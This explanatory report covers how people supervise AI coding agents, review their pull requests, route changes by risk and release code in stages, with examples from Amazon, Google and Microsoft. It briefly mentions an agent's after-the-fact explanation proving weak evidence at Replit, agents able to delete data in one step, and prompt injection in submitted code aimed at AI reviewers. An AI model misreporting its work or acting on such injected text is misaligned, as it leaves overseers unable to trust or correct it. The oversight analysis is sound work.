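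Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has newer figures, from companies' use of Claude Code up to late April 2026. It puts the 99th percentile of turn length at 27 minutes and the 99.9th at 94. These times include idle periods, and the companies may differ from Anthropic's users in general, so the figures don't show that agents worked twice as long as in January. In 83 percent of the longest turns, a person was active for at most 30 percent of the time. The data can't distinguish stopping an agent from giving it more information.

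### Which supervision developers hand over

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, looked at how watching fits into the rest of a developer's work. They observed 19 experienced developers, who each worked on a task of their own for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. Park and colleagues identified seven stages:

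- Plan: set the goal, the limits and what counts as success.
- Monitor: follow the agent as it works.
- Wait: leave it running and do something else.
- Review: compare the finished work with what was intended.
- Teach: send the agent a correction.
- Manual Fix: make the correction by hand.
- Update Assets: record lessons in instruction files or other material for later tasks.

The framework builds on an older one for autopilots and industrial robots, which had no stage for waiting. These developers treated waiting as distinct from monitoring and often alternated between the two. While they waited, some planned their next task and one watched YouTube. When they monitored, they sometimes sent the agent a further instruction without stopping it.

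Park and colleagues then used the stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026. Developers in these threads divided supervision in three ways.

| Who supervises | While the agent runs | After it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or scripts | Other agents detect that one is stuck and help it | One agent reviews another's code and returns it until it finds no faults |
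| Both | A relay passes messages between agents, and freezes and alerts the developer if something odd happens | Agents make routine checks before the developer reviews the code |
| The developer | The developer reads the agent's reasoning to steer it | The developer makes small corrections and sometimes rewrites a risky function |

Developers handed review to the agent more than any other stage. They made small corrections themselves because explaining them could take longer, and they kept some other work so that they would still understand the code. Several used hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. One developer's hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, so failures appeared before the agent built more edits on top of them.

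These arrangements come from the threads with the most discussion of supervision, mostly on forums for two coding agents, so they may be more elaborate than most. Park and colleagues did not measure whether handing supervision to agents let more faults through.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Waiting also gives developers a reason to start another agent. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several at once. Eight of them usually ran three, and all 14 said that coordinating and monitoring them took real effort.

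Research on people who control several robots offers a formula, called fan-out, for estimating the limit:

agents per person = (time an agent can work alone / time each interaction takes) + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes four, Ruth can supervise 20 / 4 + 1 = 6 agents, because while one works alone she can spend four minutes with each of the other five.

This assumes that she switches instantly and that no two agents need her at once. If waiting and switching add two minutes to each interaction, the result falls to 20 / (4 + 2) + 1 = 4.3, or about four agents. Recalling what each agent was doing can easily take two minutes. One developer who returned to a session "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot".

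Reviewing finished work further reduces the number of agents Ruth can supervise, because she can't help the other agents while she reviews. Suppose each task has three rounds of 20 minutes alone and six minutes with Ruth, followed by a 30-minute review. The agent works alone for 60 minutes per task, and Ruth spends 18 + 30 = 48 minutes on each task. If the agent waits for her review before starting another task, she can supervise 60 / 48 + 1 = 2.25 agents, or about two. If it starts the next task without waiting, even two agents create 96 minutes of work for her every 78 minutes, and unreviewed changes pile up.

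Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Fan-out also depends on whether "can work alone" means how long an agent stays productive or how long it is safe to leave unwatched. An agent may stay productive for 20 minutes but be able to do serious harm within five. With five minutes as the limit and six for each interaction, the formula gives 1.8, so Ruth shouldn't supervise even two agents this way. Tighter access limits could make it safe to leave each agent alone for longer, which would let her supervise more of them.

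Long and colleagues tested a tool that planned which coding tickets could run in parallel and displayed which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers worked on six tickets for up to 20 minutes, once with the tool and once without it. With the tool, they completed an average of 5.69 tickets instead of 4.19 and ran about one more agent at the busiest point. Their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of 7. But their ratings of how much control they had, and of how well their interventions redirected the agents, did not rise significantly.

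The experiment left out code review, so it can't show how many agents these developers could supervise through to a finished change. One participant said the tool made them "less likely to ask follow-up questions", which suggests that some of the time saved may come from looking less closely.

### Signals that call a person back

A person running several agents can't watch them all, so she relies on signals to know when to look. The simplest signal is a question from the agent. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Developers in Long and colleagues' study said that questions and errors were the signals they most reliably missed. A missed question usually only delays the work, because the agent waits for an answer. The greater danger is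 that the agent makes an assumption without realizing it, and so doesn't ask.

A budget limit stops the agent after a set time, cost or number of actions, whether or not the agent has recognised a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Limits are good at stopping an agent that repeats the same failed step, but they rarely prevent a deletion, which takes only one step. They can also stop harmless work. Jellyfish Research found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. If most stops interrupt harmless work, people will raise the limit or click "continue" without looking.

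An alert about departures from the plan requires a plan precise enough to check. One developer on Reddit defined "done" as a passing test with no changes outside a named file, and a script can check both. At the shop, a script could alert Ruth when the agent edits anything outside the payment code. It would miss code that creates a new reference number for each attempt, because that mistake is inside the payment code. It would also miss that a failing payment can hold a worker for 40 seconds, because that fault is in the plan itself. A stricter rule would catch more departures, but many would be sensible, such as an edit to a second file that the plan should have included.

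A second agent can compare the meaning of the code with the plan, so it might spot the reference number. But it may miss the same problems as the first, which is why some developers on Reddit use models from different companies to check each other. Even a correct alert doesn't help if the person dismisses it. Long and colleagues describe a study of over 100 developers in which 56 percent accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning, and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

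An ordinary alert helps Ruth notice a problem sooner, but the agent keeps working while she tries to understand it. The relay that freezes the agent when something odd happens gives her as long as she needs to review the problem before work continues. In the load test, the shop could stop both the agent and the test after 1,000 requests. If that rule were wrong four times a day and each pause lasted 10 minutes, the agent would lose 40 minutes a day, which is probably better than having the payment company block every team. For alerts that are wrong more often, or about mistakes that are easy to reverse, it may be better to let the agent continue while she looks.

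## Reviewing code before it is merged

The changes in an agent's pull request stay out of the shared code until someone merges them, so a reviewer can still block them. The reviewer also has no five-minute deadline like the one Ruth faced during the load test. Review becomes weak when the reviewer doesn't understand the changes, or has so many other pull requests to review that there is no time to try.

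### What a reviewer does

The pull request for the shop's checkout change contains a description, a diff and a list of test results. The reviewer reads the description to learn what the change is for, then reads the changed lines and opens other files that depend on them. If unsure, the reviewer may run the code or ask the author questions. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code until the reviewer approves or rejects the change.

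Like the plan, the diff doesn't show how many workers the shop has, because that number is in a file the change didn't touch. Only a reviewer who already knows that number is likely to work out what the extra attempts could do.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, found that understanding the change was the main difficulty in reviewing. They watched 17 Microsoft employees review code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Forty-four percent of the programmers gave finding defects as their top reason for review, but only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, mostly small slips in logic. Twice as many comments suggested tidier or more readable code. Ninety-one percent of the programmers said they took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew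 the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed.

A review that finds no defects can still be useful. The author may learn a better way to write something, and the reviewer learns how that part of the system works and can then help maintain it. One manager wanted reviews to prepare "backup developers" for code that only one or two experts understood. At the shop, an on-call engineer who had reviewed the checkout change carefully might have remembered the four attempts on Friday evening.

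### When an agent is the author

Agents tend to submit more code at a time. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which larger agent-written pull requests merged less often. It also cites one in which most rejected pull requests were closed without a comment on any line of code, so it may be hard to tell from a rejection what was wrong.

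An agent's mistakes can be hard to see because the code around them is tidy. Inconsistent names or a half-finished comment may warn a reviewer that a human author was in a hurry, but an agent can produce neat code with a clear description even when it has misunderstood the ticket. The reviewer then has fewer easy corrections to make and has to look for faults in what the code does, which the programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's study considered the review task that needs the most understanding.

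The reviewer may also have no colleague who can explain the reasoning. Microsoft's reviewers went to talk to the author in 20 to 40 percent of reviews. The engineer who gave the agent its ticket can explain the purpose, but may not know why the code waits 10 seconds between two steps. Any explanation the agent gives afterward is weak evidence, as it was at Replit. A reviewer can get firmer evidence by asking for a test that would fail if the explanation were wrong.

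Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the same agent wrote both. Suppose an agent assumes that a payment that times out did not go through. It writes code that retries the payment with a new reference number, then a test in which the payment company fails before charging the card. The test passes, as would any others built on that assumption, but none would cover a timeout that happens after the card is charged. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which errors in AI-written checks clustered tightly, while people's errors were more varied. The AI-written tests tended to cover the kinds of mistakes that models make and miss others.

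Research on whether people read agents' changes is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. Much of this seems to reflect the projects involved. In projects where the data included pull requests from both agents and people, 71 percent of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65 percent of the people's. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's.

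Comments differed more between agents' and people's pull requests than coverage did. In these projects, 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. Such an instruction keeps the work moving but doesn't show that the person has judged the code. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues counted as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

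Maintainers seem to hold agents to a stricter standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent-written pull requests with 953 written by people in the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' pull requests and 53 percent of the people's. Almost all the approved pull requests in both groups were merged. Among those without approval, 61 percent of the people's were merged anyway, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12 percent of the agents'. Review was therefore closer to a requirement for agents than for people who had permission to bypass it.

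A few heavy users may account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. When the analysis weighted the results by contributor, the gap disappeared. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agentic tools, to below 30 percent. Their work therefore already received less review than other people's before those tools arrived.

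### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so its results may be better than most companies could expect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

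The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer's output rose 30 percent after starting to use AI while those colleagues' output rose 10 percent, the study would attribute only the difference to AI. This removes the effect of company-wide changes, but developers chose when to start, and some may have changed how they worked at the same time.

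Developers' output rose about 12 percent when they started using AI and rose further as they used it more. The study's main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, though stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. Unadjusted monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
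|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. On the same scale, the number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing at least as much detailed review as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

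AI-authored pull requests also took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to a merge or closure, after adjustment for the author, the month and the size of the change. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code. The two results may differ because the company study compared changes by the same author in the same month.

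### What flat revert rates can show

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as human review became lighter. If the lighter review had let through many changes that broke things immediately, engineers would probably have reverted more. He and colleagues therefore interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

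The company merged far more changes, so a similar share of reverts still meant more reverts in total. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the study estimates that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests. An average can also hide a problem in one part of the system. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, or 2 percent. Payments account for 200 of the changes and 10 of the reverts. A year later, the company merges 3,000 changes a month and reverts 55, or 1.8 percent, including 20 of the 200 changes to payments. The overall revert rate has fallen, but the rate for payments has doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

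Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has found yet, such as the one in the shop's retry code before Friday. Even after the outage, an engineer might switch off the retries or lower the limit, which would count as an ordinary fix rather than a revert. He and colleagues also looked for such fixes. Within seven days of an AI-authored change, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests a busier author more than a faulty change.

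Neither measure shows whether anyone understands the code. A change may work for years and still be hard to modify because an agent wrote it and the reviewer approved it without reading it closely.

### Why a review queue grows suddenly

When changes arrive at random times and reviews vary in length, a simple queueing formula gives the average time a change waits for one reviewer:

average wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × average review time.

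Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. Suppose one engineer at the shop reviews code 40 hours a week and a review takes 30 minutes on average, so the engineer can handle 80 changes a week. If 40 arrive, utilisation is 50 percent and the average wait is 0.5 / 0.5 × 30 = 30 minutes. If 76 arrive, which is slightly less than twice as many, utilisation is 95 percent and the average wait is 0.95 / 0.05 × 30 = 570 minutes (9.5 hours), 19 times as long.

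This is because a busy reviewer has little time to catch up. Suppose eight extra changes arrive on a Monday. A reviewer who usually gets 40 changes a week has time for 40 more and clears the backlog in about a day. A reviewer who usually gets 76 has time for only four more, so the backlog takes about two weeks to clear, and another busy day will probably come before then. At 80 changes a week, the formula has no finite answer and the queue keeps growing.

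Reviewers' load doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. Anyone who was already using more than half of their available review time could not have kept up without reviewing faster. The slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

A reviewer can also clear the queue by reading less carefully. The table below adds two illustrative assumptions: one change in 20 has a serious fault, and halving the reading time lowers the share of faults the reviewer catches from 60 to 30 percent.

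| | 40 changes a week | 76 changes a week | 76 a week, read in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review | 30 min | 30 min | 15 min |
| Utilisation | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Average wait | 30 min | 570 min | about 14 min |
| Faulty changes approved per week | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

In the last column, the wait is shorter than it was before the extra work arrived. A manager who tracks waiting times and merged changes would conclude that the problem was solved. The reviewer may not have decided to lower the standard, since each review only has to be a little quicker than the one before. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect from people who had run out of time, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since some of those changes may have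 needed no comment.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages of its retail website, Amazon reportedly decided that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times, describes this requirement and an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and the reference to generative AI had been deleted from the second before the meeting.

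Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the advice. It mainly argued that its systems had let a user error spread further than they should have.

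The two accounts of the incidents can both be accurate, because the briefing covered several months while Amazon's statement covered a few outages within about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", since it includes an engineer typing a command on an AI tool's advice. The accounts conflict on the rule itself. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It is therefore uncertain whether Amazon ever applied such a rule.

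A rule like this would still have some advantages. A senior engineer is more likely to know about undocumented dependencies and has the standing to refuse a change that a manager wants released. Junior engineers could also learn from the senior engineer's comments.

However, seniority is a poor substitute for knowing the code. The programmers Bacchelli and Bird studied valued familiarity with the files, and a mid-level engineer who maintains the checkout code may know it better than a senior engineer from another team. The rule also wouldn't cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes. There would be many of these, since He and colleagues found that AI raised output by similar amounts at most levels of seniority.

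The rule could also take up much of the senior engineers' week. Suppose a team has eight junior and mid-level engineers and two senior ones. If each of the eight opens 10 pull requests a week and uses AI for nine of them, the senior engineers have 72 to approve. At 20 minutes each, that takes 24 hours, or 12 hours per senior engineer. The 10 pull requests a week and the 90 percent share are close to the figures at He and colleagues' company in April 2026, and the other numbers are illustrative. If the two senior engineers had only three hours each, they could spend only five minutes on each pull request. Engineers in a hurry would also have a reason not to mention that they had used AI.

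The rule probably would not have helped much in the one incident that Amazon attributes partly to an AI tool. If the engineer made the change by hand, it might not have counted as AI-assisted. If it did go to a reviewer, the reviewer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the problem.

### Smaller changes and risk-based routing

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that in the same period, Amazon also added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. The added friction depends on what a change could break, regardless of who wrote it or whether they used AI.

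A team can apply the same idea to its review queue. If the shop lets 30 of its 76 weekly changes merge after automated checks alone, people have 46 left to review. Utilisation falls to 57.5 percent and the average wait to about 40 minutes, even though reviewers read no faster. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for how many of the rest people should review and how thoroughly, and monitoring which code people no longer read.

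A harmful change can skip review if the shop puts it in the wrong group. A one-line edit to a time limit looks harmless but can stop checkout, which a 500-line change to help pages can't do. The shop could sort changes by what they touch and send anything that affects payments, logins, stored data or shared time limits to a person who knows that system. It could also have someone review a random sample of the changes that skipped review, to learn whether the sorting works.

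Smaller changes are easier to review because a reviewer can keep more of each one in mind. An agent can separate a refactoring (a rearrangement that shouldn't change what the code does) from the new retry code in a few minutes, a chore a person might resent. But splitting doesn't reduce the amount of code to read, and five reviewers who each approve one piece may miss what the pieces do together. Larger agent-written changes are merged less often, but this doesn't show that splitting them would help, since the tasks may also be harder.

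### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI reviewers don't tire or leave changes waiting in a queue. They can comment within minutes on unused code, missing error handling and small logic errors, which accounted for much of what Microsoft's reviewers wrote in 2013. People could then spend their time on the purpose and wider effects of a change.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers altogether. It considers the objection that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change when a person would admit to being unsure. The evidence from He and colleagues weakens that contrast, because the people in their study approved half of all pull requests without comment. The paper also discusses the objections that submitted code could contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewer, and that a model that writes a certain kind of security flaw may overlook that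 flaw when it reviews.

Shared training is one source of such blind spots. Two models that learned from much the same code may both accept a common but wrong solution. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options and wrong answers chosen at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

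*When Does a Second Model Help?* also measured the overlap between two code reviews, which is the number of problems both found divided by the number at least one found. For two reviews by the same model, the overlap was 52.2 percent, so even a second run of the same model finds some new problems. But the measure doesn't count problems that both reviews missed. The more misses the reviews share, the less a team gains from adding another review.

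An AI reviewer can also miss a fault because it lacks information, and using a model from another company doesn't fix that. The shop's agent had no information about the 200 workers, and a reviewer given only the ticket and the diff won't have it either. Spiros Xanthos, whose company Resolve AI sells tools for running software, said in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* that models mainly look at code, while experienced developers know how the live system behaves. If the shop gave its AI reviewer the worker settings and a week of payment timings, the reviewer might catch the fault even if it used the same model as the agent that wrote the code.

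AI reviewers can also report faults in correct code, and more detailed prompts can make this worse, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). An agent that acts on every comment may then break working code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct, and counts faults fixed separately from faults introduced. A team could run the same test on old changes whose faults it already knows.

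### Reviewing specifications and tests

A person can review what the code is supposed to do and how the tests check it, instead of reading every line. For the checkout change, the specification might have three requirements: a customer never pays twice, a failed payment never holds a worker for more than 15 seconds, and customers who don't pay by card can still check out when the card company is slow. Reading these takes a few minutes. The reviewer then checks that each requirement has a test that would fail if the code violated it, such as a test in which the card is charged and the request then times out.

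This makes it harder for an agent's assumptions to go unnoticed, because the expected result comes from a person. The number of changes waiting also doesn't affect a test's result. A test of the third requirement would have exposed Friday's fault if it had slowed every card payment at once. But somebody would have had to think of testing that, and Ruth did not when she read the plan. An AI tool could suggest requirements that people have missed, as long as a person decides which ones the shop accepts.

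Tests cover only the cases someone has written down, and passing them doesn't mean a second person can maintain the code. A person still needs to read the parts that are hard to test or where a mistake would do serious damage. In the shop's checkout change, those would be the few lines that decide whether to charge a card again.

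## Releasing a change in stages and rolling it back

A reviewer has to predict what a change will do when real customers use it. In a staged release, a team gives the change to a few customers first, measures what happens and decides whether to continue. The shop's one-day release to 5 percent of customers did not reveal the checkout fault because the payment company worked normally that day.

### How a staged release works

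A typical staged release has four steps:

1. An engineer sends a small share of traffic to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one.
2. Monitoring software compares the error rates and delays of the two groups. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a busy evening affects both.
3. If the new version does no worse over a set period, the engineer widens the release, for example to 25 percent, then 50, then everyone.
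4. If it does worse, the engineer pauses at the current share to investigate, or rolls back.

Many teams control the share with a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program runs. The team can install the new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for chosen customers. Turning it off is usually faster than reinstalling the old version. With a flag for the retries, Ruth could have stopped the extra payment attempts on Friday and left the rest of the change in place.

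Changing a flag can itself cause an outage. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that a configuration change in May 2025 mistakenly disabled a flag in the company's service for renting virtual machines, causing problems that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. So teams have reason to release flag changes in stages too.

### What people still decide

Software can carry out all four steps, including the rollback, but people have to choose what it measures, which results should stop the release, and how long each stage lasts.

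The shop measured the error rate, which would not have revealed the fault even if the payment company had slowed down during the first stage. Card payments would have failed equally often under both versions. The difference was that each failing payment held a worker for 40 seconds instead of 10. With ten card customers a second, the number of busy workers depends on how many customers have the new code:

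| Customers on the new code | Workers busy with card payments, of 200 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 + 95 customers per 10 seconds: 115 |
| 25% | 175 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 100% | 400 |

In the first row, 100 customers try to pay by card every 10 seconds, five of them with the new code. Those five each occupy a worker four times as long as the others, so the total is 5 × 4 + 95 = 115 workers. Checkout would have stayed up at that stage, but comparing worker time per payment between the old and new code would have exposed the fault. The shop also went from 5 percent of customers to all of them in one step. A stage at 25 percent would have left few spare workers in a slowdown, and an engineer might have noticed the shortage before checkout stopped.

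The length of a stage determines which conditions the new code runs under. If a shop is busiest at the weekend, a change released on a Tuesday may need to stay in its current stage until the weekend is over. Longer stages also delay useful changes, so a team might give a new help page an hour and a payment change a week.

Resuming a release takes more judgement than pausing it. Suppose errors rise, the software pauses the release, and an hour later errors are back to normal. If they fell only because a payment company's service recovered, the fault is still in the code. Someone needs to find out why the errors stopped before widening the release. They have time to do this because most customers are still on the old version.

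### How many requests the first stage needs

Suppose 0.1 percent of requests normally fail and a faulty change doubles that to 0.2 percent. In 1,000 requests, the shop would expect one error from a sound change and two from the faulty one. Two errors are weak evidence of a fault, because a sound change would by chance produce at least two about a quarter of the time.

The table shows how this improves with more requests. Each threshold is the lowest error count that would pause fewer than 5 percent of sound releases. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a given number of rare, independent events.

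| Requests | Errors expected at 0.1% | Errors expected at 0.2% | Pause at | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.9% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3.2% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 3.4% | 3% |

The first stage therefore needs roughly 10,000 requests to catch the doubling five times out of six, and 20,000 to catch it nearly always. If the shop averages one payment a second over the day, 5 percent of customers make 4,320 payments a day, so its one-day stage would miss the doubling about half the time. The shop could extend the stage to more than two days to reach 10,000, or start with 12 percent of customers, which would take only a day but expose more people to any fault.

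These figures assume that the shop knows its normal error rate accurately and that errors are independent. One customer who tries five times can produce five errors, so the shop may need more data. Checking the count every few minutes against a threshold meant for the whole stage can also cause extra false alarms or misses, depending on how the team applies it. And 10,000 payments provide little evidence about code that runs only when a payment times out. If one payment in 1,000 times out, the retry code will have run about ten times.

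### Approval by people outside the team

Some companies also require a senior manager or a change advisory board, a group that considers proposed changes, to approve a release. DORA, now part of Google Cloud, researches how organisations build and run software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined how such approval relates to performance. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people and grouped them by how often their teams released, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they restored service and what share of changes caused failures.

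Respondents whose organisations required this kind of outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that the approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases and lead teams to release larger batches less often, which may make each release riskier.

The survey can't establish that approval caused these results, though DORA describes them that way. It collected answers at one point in time, so it can't rule out that companies with frequent outages set up boards in response. DORA recruited respondents through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, which probably favoured people already interested in its methods. Two of DORA's four measures concern speed, so a board could lower a team's ranking just by causing delays.

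The lack of a safety benefit matters more when deciding where to put human reviewers. Forrester's *The New Change Management* also reports that sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or the failure rate. A review by Britain's financial regulator, quoted by sysdesign-wiki, found that boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and that some rejected none in 2019. The boards may still have been useful, because teams may withdraw weak proposals before a meeting.

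DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends automated checks, review by a colleague before merging, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It would have boards coordinate teams and settle business trade-offs. This arrangement could have helped the shop if a board had brought in whoever ran the servers.

DORA's 2025 report on AI-assisted work, based on almost 5,000 respondents, associated AI use with faster delivery but less stable software, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme*. It did not show that AI-generated code caused more failures, and the growing number of changes may partly explain the lower stability. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, lists small batches and reliable rollbacks among the report's protections. DORA's 2026 report on returns from AI warns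 that testing and change approval become bottlenecks as developers produce code faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026).

More changes also make staged releases harder to interpret. If the shop merges 15 changes a day and each takes two days to reach everyone, about 30 are partly released at any time. When errors rise, an engineer has to work out which of them is responsible. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company has changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

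### Google's outage of June 2025

The code behind Google's outage had already passed through a staged release. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, which checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within their quotas. Engineers released the feature region by region, but the faulty code didn't run during the release because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report.

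Google had released the new code gradually, but on 12 June the system copied a policy update containing blank fields to every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. They had a switch for turning off the faulty part, and had applied it everywhere within about 40 minutes. In one large region, the restarting programs then overloaded a database, so full recovery there took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. A shorter report by Google (2025) gives the length of the whole incident as three hours.

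Google said a feature flag would have caught the problem before it reached customers, because Google turns flags on gradually, starting with internal projects. This would have worked only if the blank fields had reached the new code during those early stages. If Google had already turned the feature on everywhere, the same update could still have crashed the new code. Google also promised to roll out this kind of data in stages, with time to detect problems, which addresses the trigger directly.

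The outage also took down Google's public status page and some customers' monitoring. An engineer can't judge a release by its effects if the monitoring fails along with the service, so a team should keep some monitoring on separate systems.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Waiting longer at each stage probably wouldn't have prevented Microsoft's outage. In July 2026, the company released a fix to the gateway servers that direct traffic for Microsoft 365, its email and office service. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said the release took several weeks and caused no visible problems for more than three months.

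The fix contained a fault in how the servers handled locks, which stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. Under certain traffic, so many tasks waited for a lock that servers stopped responding. Newer machines with more processor cores were affected most. Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and mostly older, less powerful machines, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026).

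About 15 hours before the outage on 12 November, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched to the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. If traffic spreads evenly, losing 14 percent of capacity gives each remaining server about 16 percent more work (1 / 0.86 = 1.16). As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others, making them more likely to fail too, and more than 80 percent eventually stopped responding.

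IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Rolling back the code was not enough, and engineers also had to disconnect servers in batches, install a correction and restart them. Microsoft then brought traffic back gradually, checking stability at each stage, much as in a staged release.

Microsoft denied that AI agents had played any role, calling the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). The company's later incident report also attributes the outage to the gateway fault, but Microsoft labelled that report preliminary, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The outage is useful here as evidence about staged releases, whether people or AI write the code.

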